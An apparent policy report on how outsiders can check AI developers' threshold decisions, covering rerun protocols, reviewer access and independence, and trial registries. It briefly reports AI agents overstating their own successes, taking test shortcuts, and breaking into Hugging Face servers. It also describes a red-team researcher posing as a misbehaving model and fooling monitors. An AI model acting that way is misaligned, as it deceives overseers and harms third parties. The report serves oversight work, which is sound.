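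### Leading and lagging indicators

A better training method shows up first in small experiments, then in pretraining loss, then in internal test scores, and only after a model is released does it show up in the public index. A threshold decision that relies on the public index will therefore come late. If models come out four months after the developer finishes them and detection takes another six, ten months pass before anyone outside the developer can confirm that the pace of progress has doubled. By then, AI would have made as much progress as it used to make in twenty months.

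Leading indicators shorten this delay but are less certain. An improvement in a small experiment may disappear in a large model, and a drop in loss may add little to what the final model can do. Developers can also influence these indicators more easily, because they choose which experiments to run and which text to measure the loss on. METR saw several of these indicators at Anthropic, including measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model, but readers of the public report mostly have only the index.

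A reviewer can find out how far to trust a leading indicator by comparing its past readings with later results. For example, one indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied a speedup of 1.97. If that indicator had typically been off by 0.3 in either direction for the previous five models, the reading would be consistent with a speedup of anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.3, which supports "cannot rule out" but neither of the other verdicts. If it had typically been off by only 0.01, the reading would be good evidence that the pace had not quite doubled.

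Since the index takes about half a year to respond, a developer could start precautions when a leading indicator shows a speedup and end them only when the index shows none. A false alarm would then lead to several months of extra security and monitoring. If the developer also waited for the index before starting precautions, it would go without them during the months when progress was speeding up.

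## Rerunning the evidence: lessons from artifact evaluation

An outside reviewer can check a developer's test scores by rerunning the tests. Computer scientists call this kind of check artifact evaluation. They have organised it since 2011, when the software engineering conference FSE first had a committee examine the code behind its papers (Beyer and Winter, 2025). The record of these evaluations gives a good idea of how often reruns fail and why.

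### How conferences check artifacts

After a conference accepts a paper, the authors send their artifacts to a separate committee, which often includes graduate students. For USENIX Security 2026, secartifacts' *Submission instructions* also ask for an appendix of at most three pages that lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one.

Many committees begin with a short trial run, in which evaluators check that they can open the artifact, build the software and run a minimal example. NDSS, another security conference, allowed a week for this in 2026. Authors can fix any problems the evaluators report. In the full run, the evaluators repeat the experiments behind the main claims. Their results must be close enough to support those claims, but the numbers don't have to be identical. If an experiment takes very long, authors can propose a smaller version.

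The committee then awards badges. Most conferences follow the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sysartifacts' *Badges* reproduces:

- *Artifacts Available*: the authors have placed the artifacts in a public archive.
- *Artifacts Evaluated – Functional*: the artifacts are documented, consistent and complete, and other people can run them.
- *Results Reproduced*: someone other than the authors has obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts.

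ACM has a separate badge, *Results Replicated*, for results that have been obtained again with independently built artifacts. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so on older papers each badge has the other's current meaning.

Much of artifact evaluation is still voluntary, but for its 2026 conference, USENIX made acceptance conditional on a check that the artifacts are available. Authors who can't share an artifact must justify this when they submit the paper. If the reviewers disagree, the authors must share it or the conference rejects the paper. The checks that artifacts work and reproduce the paper's results remain optional.

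### How often a rerun works

Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, tried to obtain and build the code behind 402 computer systems papers. They succeeded within 30 minutes for 32.3 percent of the papers, and for 48.3 percent with extra effort. This was a much easier test than reproducing a result, because building code only means turning it into a program that starts.

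Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* reports that volunteers who rechecked the study found 34 papers whose code it had wrongly listed as not building. They found no code wrongly listed as building, though authors whose code had supposedly failed had more reason to ask for a recheck. A reviewer who can't get a developer's test to run should therefore let the developer respond before reporting a failure.

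Participation has grown quickly since then. Secartifacts' *Results* lists 38 artifacts evaluated at NDSS in 2024 and 114 in 2026, of which 70 earned the badge for reproduced results. In 2025, 90 percent of the NDSS authors who asked for that badge received it. These high rates partly reflect who applies and what the committees aim to do. The programming languages conference POPL told authors in 2020 that its committee "targets a 100% acceptance rate". That target makes sense if the aim is to help authors share working code, but a reviewer of a threshold decision can't have a target for how many developers pass.

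A badge is also weak evidence that an artifact will work later. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) tried to run 97 artifacts that had earned the highest badge and succeeded with 43. About 12 percent had missing parts or could not be found. Of the rest, 27 percent needed hard-to-get resources, and 22 percent did not run within an hour.

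Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, looked at 2,009 papers from four security conferences. They found artifacts for 579 of the papers and could run 35 percent of those artifacts. Two of the conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017. Evaluated artifacts at ACSAC were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than unevaluated ones, but there was no clear difference at WiSec.

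ACSAC's evaluators spent a month going back and forth with authors, who could repair their artifacts several times, while WiSec's authors submitted theirs and later received a verdict. Authors with better code may also have been more likely to apply, and ACSAC had other advantages, such as more papers and possibly more staff. Still, it seems reasonable to let a developer fix its package during a trial run, as long as the reviewer records every change and nobody negotiates the final result.

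The checks also take a lot of time. The supercomputing conference SC25 allotted eight hours of work to each artifact. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems conference EuroSys needed 98 committee members in 2025.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Asking authors what they have documented is a less demanding approach. In 2019 the machine learning conference NeurIPS started a reproducibility programme that encouraged authors to submit code, invited volunteers to reproduce papers, and introduced a checklist. Three other leading AI conferences later adopted checklists, and a fourth introduced an optional statement.

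*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from these five conferences. The share with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, but the rise began years before the checklists. Coakley and colleagues compared trends before and after the checklists for seven kinds of documentation at each conference. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, about what one would expect by chance.

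Hardware descriptions were the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that included them had been rising by 0.8 points a year and then rose by 11.7. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, which may be why the checklist worked there. A checklist for developers would probably get them to name the model version and budget, but would do less to get them to hand over transcripts. Under USENIX's rule, authors who withhold artifacts without good reason lose their place at the conference, which gives them a much stronger incentive to share.

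### AI agents as evaluators

Agents could make reruns much faster. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code of published papers. The best agent now succeeds on all 39 tasks of the corrected version. In a small randomised study with 20 papers, agents more than halved the time people needed to reproduce results. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit.

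Reproducing a paper is harder when its code or trained model is missing. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) gave four agents one attempt each at 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The study set the target result, the tolerance and the compute limit for each paper in advance. The best agents reproduced 41 percent of the papers released with code, data and trained models, 27 percent of those missing the trained model and 15 percent of those missing the code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest current models would presumably do better.

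A run cost $12.21 on average, far less than a day of an expert's time. But the agents were unreliable at reporting their own success. They reported 128 successes, while the separate language model that graded the logs confirmed 73. One agent reported 43 and had 10 confirmed, and another reported fewer successes than it had. A reviewer who uses agents should therefore check the logs and outputs and ignore the agent's summary. Ideally, the agents would also come from a company other than the one under review.

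Independent teams using coding agents can disagree about the same paper. In a 19-day challenge in the summer of 2026, 1,221 participants used agents to check 2,226 papers from the machine learning conference ICML. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that the teams fully reproduced 266 papers and that different teams reached conflicting results on 242.

Clear written rules reduce such conflicts. When two researchers on Wu's team independently assigned badges to 24 artifacts, they agreed on only 54 percent. They disagreed on questions such as whether "functional" requires a full run or a representative one. After they settled these questions in writing, they agreed on all 24, though by then they had discussed the same artifacts. Their agreement was still strong on 60 new artifacts. An agent that followed the rules matched the final human verdict on 71 percent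 of the new artifacts, at about 12 cents each, which is accurate enough for a first pass but not for judging whether a threshold has been crossed.

### The evidence package

A developer that wants others to be able to rerun its evidence could hand over the following package with each threshold decision.

| Item | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim sheet | Each claim, the runs behind it and the decision that relies on it | Public |
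| Model identifier | Name and date of the exact version, its settings, and a hash of its weights | Public |
| Task set | All the tasks, or a sealed random sample that a third party holds | A few examples public; the rest for the reviewer |
| Agent software | The exact version of the tools around the model | Reviewer; public if the developer already sells it |
| Prompts | Every instruction the model received | Reviewer; public when the tasks retire |
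| Budgets | Tokens, time, money and attempts allowed per task | Public |
| Random seeds | The numbers that determined random choices, such as the order of tasks | Public after the run |
| Full transcripts | Every message, command and output, with times | Reviewer |
| Scoring code | The program or instructions for graders, and the answers | Code public; answers for the reviewer |
| Human baselines | How many people took the test, their experience, time and results | Public, without names |
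| Excluded runs | Every run left out of the score, with the reason | Counts and reasons public; transcripts for the reviewer |

The claim sheet serves the same purpose as the conference appendix. Without one, a reviewer may get the software to run and still not know which output corresponds to which claim. Olszewski and colleagues found that more than 65 percent of the artifacts they examined had unclear output.

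Agent software can matter as much as the model. In the study by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 51 percent of the tasks with one agent program and 95 percent with another. A developer that names only the model omits a factor that can change the score by 44 points. The settings should come from the run itself, since people sometimes describe them wrongly. For 7 of the 100 papers in RECLAIM, a setting in the released files differed from the one reported in the paper.

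Rerunning an agent with the same random seed may not produce the same transcript, because the agent works on a live computer, where small differences in timing or hardware can change what it does. The original transcripts are more useful than the seeds because a reviewer can use them to repeat the grading even if nobody can reproduce the run.

### What has to stay inside the developer

No developer will hand a reviewer the weights of its best model, so the reviewer has to run the test on the developer's computers. Conferences already let authors give evaluators remote access to special hardware. At USENIX Security, an artifact too sensitive to publish can still earn the badges for function and reproduction. Evaluators must keep it confidential and delete it afterwards.

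When readers can't run the code themselves, they have to trust the evaluators. Collberg's team counted code that required a nondisclosure agreement as unavailable, according to the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*. A reviewer's report should likewise distinguish results that anyone can rerun from results that only the reviewer could.

When the test is run at the developer, the reviewer may also be given the wrong model, probably by accident. To check, the reviewer can hash the weights on the server and compare the result with the published hash. If the developer doesn't allow that, the reviewer can give the model a fixed page of text and record the probability it assigns to each token. A different version would usually give clearly different probabilities.

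Models also change or disappear. Olszewski and colleagues found broken links for 56 of the artifacts they looked for, more than half of them from the previous four years. Conferences now require permanent archives that keep every version. A developer could likewise keep the tested version of a model in secure storage, along with the software needed to run it, at least until the reviewer has reported and the next Risk Report is out.

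If the developer has since changed the model, the reviewer should test both versions. The old one shows whether the original score was right, and the new one shows whether the decision still holds. A developer that withdraws a model from customers can keep a copy for this purpose. If it has to delete the weights, the reviewer should rerun the test before the deletion. Afterward, the reviewer can only regrade the old transcripts, and the report should call the result "regraded", not "reproduced".

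Some evidence is too expensive to rerun. cTuning, which helps conferences evaluate artifacts, warned in 2023 that retraining a model can take weeks or months. If a developer claims that a new training method is three times as efficient, the reviewer could instead ask for the same comparison on small models.

### A rerun protocol

Suppose a developer reports that its best model solved 140 of 200 research tasks (70 percent), while its researchers solve 85 percent. The developer cites the gap as evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. The reviewer could proceed as follows.

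1. *Filing.* The developer hands over the package and publishes its hash.
2. *Trial run.* Within a week, the reviewer runs three tasks to check access and settings. The developer can fix problems, and the reviewer logs each change.
3. *Regrading.* The reviewer applies the scoring code to all 200 original transcripts, which should give exactly 140 successes, and has people grade some of the transcripts by hand.
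4. *Sampling.* Once the developer can no longer change the package, the reviewer draws 40 tasks at random.
5. *Rerun.* The reviewer runs the 40 tasks with the same model version, software, prompts and budget.
6. *Comparison.* The reviewer checks whether the new score is within the tolerance agreed before the run, and reads both transcripts wherever a task's result has changed, plus some where it has not.
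7. *Report.* The reviewer publishes the original score, the new score, the tasks that could not be run and the developer's response.

The tolerance has to allow for chance variation between runs. Olszewski and colleagues accepted results within 10 percent of the published figure. If the model originally solved 28 of the 40 sampled tasks, that rule would accept a rerun with 26 to 30 successes. But suppose the model solves 30 of the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other 10 tasks 10 percent of the time. Two runs would then differ by three or more successes about a third of the time, so an honest developer would often fail the check.

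Keeping such false alarms to about 5 percent would require a tolerance of roughly five tasks, or 13 percentage points, either way. That is almost as large as the 15-point gap between the model and the researchers, so the rerun would be a weak test of whether the gap is real. Repeating the runs helps more if both sides do it. The tolerance shrinks to about 10 points if the reviewer runs each task five times and the developer ran it once, and to about 6 if both ran each task five times.

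Running 40 tasks five times each would cost about $56,000, at the average of $282 per run for Opus 5.5 on TasteVal. Anthropic's cost limit would allow $10,000 for ten hours of a researcher's work. If each run cost that much, the total would be $2 million, and the reviewer might run each task once and rely more on regrading.

### What a sample of 40 can catch

The rerun can also find individual results that are faulty, for example because the developer used an older model version or cut a run short. If a share *f* of the results is faulty and the reviewer checks *n* tasks at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

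1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For 40 tasks and a fault rate of 5 percent, this is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. It rises to 90 percent if the 40 tasks come from a set of only 200, because the reviewer never draws the same task twice. The table uses the simple formula.

| Faulty results | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 percent | 64 percent | 87 percent | 99 percent |
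| 10 percent | 88 percent | 99 percent | Over 99 percent |

The number of tasks to sample depends on how many faults would change the decision. In the example, even if the developer had wrongly counted 5 percent of the results (10 tasks) as failures, the true score would be 75 percent, still below the researchers' 85. Reaching 85 percent would take 30 such faults, and a sample of 40 tasks would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the model had scored 83 percent, four faults would be enough, and a sample of 40 would miss all four about 41 percent of the time.

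These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half, the chance of catching at least one falls from 87 to 64 percent. Reading the transcripts therefore matters, because a result may change between runs by luck, or stay the same when a fault occurred both times.

If the reviewer finds no faults in the sample, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. If the reviewer finds a fault, the true rate could be between less than 1 percent and about 13 percent, so the next step is to search all 200 transcripts for the same problem.

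### Getting the same answer from the wrong test

A rerun uses the developer's tasks and scoring code, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Nadgir and colleagues found errors such as wrong answers or impossible questions in 15 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks. In 20 tasks, agents could take shortcuts, for example by reading the answer from an existing file. A rerun would have produced much the same scores, with the same errors. The team found the problems by reading logs, and many only became visible once agents were good enough to reach them.

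An error-free test can also fail to support the claim. Suppose a developer cites a perfect score on the corrected CORE-Bench as evidence that its agents can reproduce published research. A reviewer could rerun all 39 tasks and get 100 percent again. But *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its papers from a platform whose projects are already reproducible. On RECLAIM, which includes papers as their authors left them, the best agent scored only 41 percent even when nothing was missing. Weaker models explain part of that gap, but rerunning CORE-Bench would not show how large the gap is.

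Checking whether the conclusion depends on the test requires replicating it with new tasks. Nadgir and colleagues did this with just 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The best agents again scored close to 100 percent, so their success was not limited to the original fields. But the new tasks also came with the authors' code, so the replication didn't test how agents do without it.

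For a threshold decision, the reviewer could ask researchers who have not seen the developer's tasks to write 40 new ones to test the same claim. If the model scored 70 percent on the original test and 72 percent on the new one, the developer's conclusion would be much more credible. If it scored 90 percent on the new one, the original score could still be reproducible, but the developer could no longer use it to support "not crossed" and would have to report "cannot rule out" until it explained the difference.

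## Securing access and independence for the reviewer

A reviewer can rerun a developer's tests only if the developer agrees, and usually does so on the developer's computers. The terms of that agreement largely determine what the reviewer can find and what the public will hear about it.

### What to agree before starting

The reviewer needs written agreement on documents, model access, interviews, time and publication. The documents should include the private version of the Risk Report, the raw results behind its figures and any internal criticism of the report, since the developer's own staff have often already found the weak points. Model access should cover the most capable model in internal use, with its reasoning visible. The reviewer should choose whom to interview. The review period should start when the last requested document arrives, because otherwise a developer can shorten the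 review by sending documents late. The reviewer should be free to publish a verdict even if some of the evidence behind it has to stay secret.

Working inside a company can reveal faults that don't appear in its documents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

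### METR's review in spring 2026

The best-documented review of a threshold decision is METR's review of the February Risk Report. On 6 March, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and details of the staff survey that METR later criticised. The team could discuss the supplement with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also used material from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

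METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. For each main claim, it gave separate ratings for whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. The separate ratings let METR endorse Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

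Even if a developer never uses its veto, a reviewer who knows that a harsh report may never be published has a reason to soften it. A developer could also commission four reviews, veto the critical one and leave the public with three favourable ones. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had then not been published, people would have asked why. Any reviewer who has to accept a veto should at least ask for the same permission.

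The February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey. Anthropic summarised this evidence or left it out instead of redacting it, so the absence of redactions doesn't mean that the public saw it. METR did not assess whether it was right to leave evidence out.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

The July version of Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can give misleading results. Reviewers must have no conflicts of interest and must have incentives to be candid, so a team whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it does not qualify. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

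| Term | METR's review, March and April 2026 | Anthropic's rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supplement on one section, plus earlier material | Private Risk Report, redacted only for legal reasons |
| Model access | Public models and METR's own earlier tests | None promised |
| Staff | Shared Slack channel | "Some time" for follow-up questions |
| Time | 52 days from supplement to final versions | Comments requested within 30 days |
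| Publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | Reviewer must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish |

The rules on documents and publication are a clear improvement. The reviewer may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review, and must judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether they affect any disagreement.

The 30 days look too short. METR reviewed only one section, and on day 30 it had sent its list of disagreements but not yet a draft. The rules also do not guarantee the reviewer model access or interviews. A reviewer could therefore follow every rule and only check Anthropic's argument against Anthropic's own description of the evidence.

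### How "not crossed" escapes review

The policy requires external review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has found to cross the automation threshold. A decision of "not crossed" or "cannot rule out" therefore never triggers a compulsory review.

Requiring review only when a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed exempts the "not crossed" decisions, which most need checking. Suppose a developer makes ten threshold decisions. Eight are "not crossed", two of them wrongly, and two are "crossed", both correctly. Compulsory review would cover only the two "crossed" decisions and miss both mistakes.

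The redaction condition leaves another gap, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report without redacting it. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove so much important information that a reader can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The February report relied on unpublished evidence that was left out rather than redacted, so it might not have counted as significantly redacted even if Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

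The Trust can request a review of any Risk Report but doesn't have to, and the review can be private. The outside review that Anthropic promises for its logging and other safeguards has no redaction condition, but it also depends on Anthropic deciding that the threshold has been met.

Anthropic's November declaration did not name a highly capable model, so it is unclear whether the Risk Report due by February 2027 must have an external review. Anthropic should settle this before it finishes the report.

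A better trigger would be a fact that someone can check in the company's records. Anthropic's policy already requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy could also require external review of every report that covers such a model, whatever Anthropic concludes about the threshold. A reviewer could then check from the work records whether the company should have asked for a review.

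### Which decisions outsiders have reviewed

The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for an outside audit of the August 2026 Risk Report. METR did review two sections, on very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic still had a veto but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

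METR had far more resources for its review of the section on automated research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent about 27 person-weeks on it, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. This was the review that found a crossing plausible. A reviewer with only the public version of the report would have missed Anthropic's doubts about whether the acceleration was below a factor of two.

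But METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report's assessment applied to. Time horizons currently double in about that time. A faster review with less access might have been more useful for deciding what to do in August, so a reviewer could publish a short preliminary verdict after 30 days and the full review later.

Anthropic has not published another Risk Report since August. METR contributed summaries, which Anthropic could edit, to the system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but neither is a review of the company's whole case on automation.

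METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that pilot, METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. However, neither the evaluation nor the pilot can support a decision about a later model, such as OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

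For any new model card, the reviewer should find out which outside body tested for self-improvement, which version of the model it tested, and whether that body could publish its own account. "External testing" in a model card may mean tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons instead.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same verdict with very different degrees of certainty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how certain a verdict is. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. The table applies the levels to a decision of "not crossed".

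| Level | Basis of the audit | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about one system | If the company's information is accurate, this model cannot replace the research staff |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of the company | Internal records support the company's decision, including its account of the pace of progress |
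| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a check of all relevant systems and processes | The decision holds for all the company's models and research, and the records behind it are sound |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception | The company is not hiding a model, a computing cluster or records that would change the decision |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

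AAL-1 can support a decision on Anthropic's substitution condition but can't settle the acceleration condition, which no audit of a single system covers. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 looks roughly like AAL-1. METR's autumn assessment came closer to AAL-2, although METR's access was still limited. No review so far could have ruled out that Anthropic was withholding something important, and a reviewer should say so even with no reason to suspect Anthropic of withholding anything.

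Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A reviewer could write, for example, that a verdict of "not crossed" applies only until the company starts using a model that scores five points higher on its capabilities index. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That interest doesn't invalidate the levels, but it is a reason for someone else to help decide who meets them.

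### Conflicts of interest and payment

Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in the company. The individuals also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The policy doesn't mention friends or former colleagues, who are much more common in a small field.

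*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, he cited bank supervision as the precedent, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

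Gyges is right about the last point, and METR's candour about its social ties doesn't remove them. But METR publicly questioned the August decision only weeks after Anthropic gave it much better access, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. The greater risk may be that METR asks for less than it needs to be sure of being invited back. One remedy is to have a second organisation, with no prior relationship with the developer, review the same evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and reports early discussions with several others.

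METR took no money from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it did accept free tokens. Refusing a fee may not make a reviewer financially independent. At $300,000 per person per year, two and a half people working for eleven weeks would cost about $160,000, while a full rerun of 40 research tasks at Anthropic's cost limit could use $2 million of computing. A reviewer that accepted free computing for such a rerun would get most of its budget from the company under review.

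Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also urge work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund could choose the reviewer and buy the computing needed for the review.

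### Secure rooms for secret material

A reviewer who takes secret documents away gives attackers a second place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

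The most sensitive material should therefore stay at the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's October arrangement works partly like this. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

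If reviewers work on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see which files they open and what they write. Reviewers could keep their notes on a separate computer that has no network connection and never leaves the room. They should also be allowed to leave with a hash of each document they read, so that they can tell if the developer later produces a different version.

For each important redaction, the reviewer should be able to publish at least whether the hidden evidence made a crossing seem more or less likely. This disclosure would rarely help a competitor. Without it, readers may know that important evidence is missing but not whether it would have made them more or less worried.

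### The OpenAI dismissals and staff as a source

Documents rarely show what a company chose not to write down, so reviewers also depend on staff. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

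Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was because of how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

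Outsiders can't tell from this whether Korbak broke a legitimate rule while doing assigned work or OpenAI used a vague rule to remove critics. In either case, other employees have learned that contact with an invited evaluator can be followed by dismissal, but not exactly what was forbidden, so the cautious response is to tell reviewers less.

Even moderate caution among staff can make interviews much less useful. Suppose 5 percent of research staff know of a problem that would change a threshold decision, and a reviewer interviews 15 people at random. The chance of meeting at least one person who knows is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. If only half of those who know are willing to speak, the chance of hearing about the problem falls to about 32 percent. The chance could be close to zero if the company picks the 15 interviewees.

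Whistleblower laws may protect some employees, but a reviewer shouldn't have to rely on them. Before the first interview, the developer should tell all research staff in writing which reviewers they may talk to, which subjects are off limits, and that it will not punish anyone for an honest mistake about the boundary. Managers should not attend the interviews or learn who took part. Anthropic's policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and the reviewer could start with them. They can compare the report with what they see at work, and the reviewer can ask each of them what it leaves out.

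## What clinical trial registries show about compulsory disclosure

A registry is a public list of studies or decisions, each entered when it begins, so readers can see which results are missing. A report on one model doesn't show which other models a developer never reported on. Suppose a developer puts six new models into internal use in a year and publishes "not crossed" decisions for four of them. Readers would see only four decisions in the reports, but with a registry they would also see two entries without a decision and could ask why.

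Medicine has more than twenty years of experience with trial registries, including laws, deadlines and the threat of fines. This experience shows which rules researchers follow and how they get around the others.

### How registration became normal

In 1997, the US Congress ordered a public registry for trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) noted that compliance was incomplete even where laws required registration. It also described how GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit for suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

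In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members' journals would not publish a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless its investigators had registered it before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. ClinicalTrials.gov listed 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73 percent.

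The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 extended compulsory registration to most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices, and required sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for the trials) to report results. People disagreed for years about which trials it covered. The government's detailed rule took effect only in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre observe in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that the confusion had undermined independent checks of compliance.

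### What sponsors have to enter, and when

*Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2020), a rule from the US health department, requires the sponsor to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names one responsible party and describes the treatment, the design, the planned number of patients and who can take part. For each primary outcome, it gives the measure and how and when the sponsor will calculate it. If the trial stops early, the sponsor must explain why. False or misleading entries can lead to fines or prosecution.

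ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated copies of earlier versions of each entry, which lets outsiders detect outcome switching. Sponsors must also confirm at least once a year that the entry is still accurate.

Sponsors must report results within one year of the primary completion date, the day they collect the last data for the primary outcome. This applies even to trials they end early, including those they abandon because the results are disappointing. They must state how many patients started and finished, give the result for every primary and secondary outcome, and label any outcome they added afterwards.

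A sponsor can delay disclosure if regulators have not yet approved the product for any use. It must certify before the one-year deadline that it intends to continue developing the product. The results are then due 30 days after approval, or after the sponsor has withdrawn its application and not resubmitted it for 210 days. The delay can last at most two years from the certification, so the public may wait three years after the trial's completion. Sponsors can also request more than one extension for good cause.

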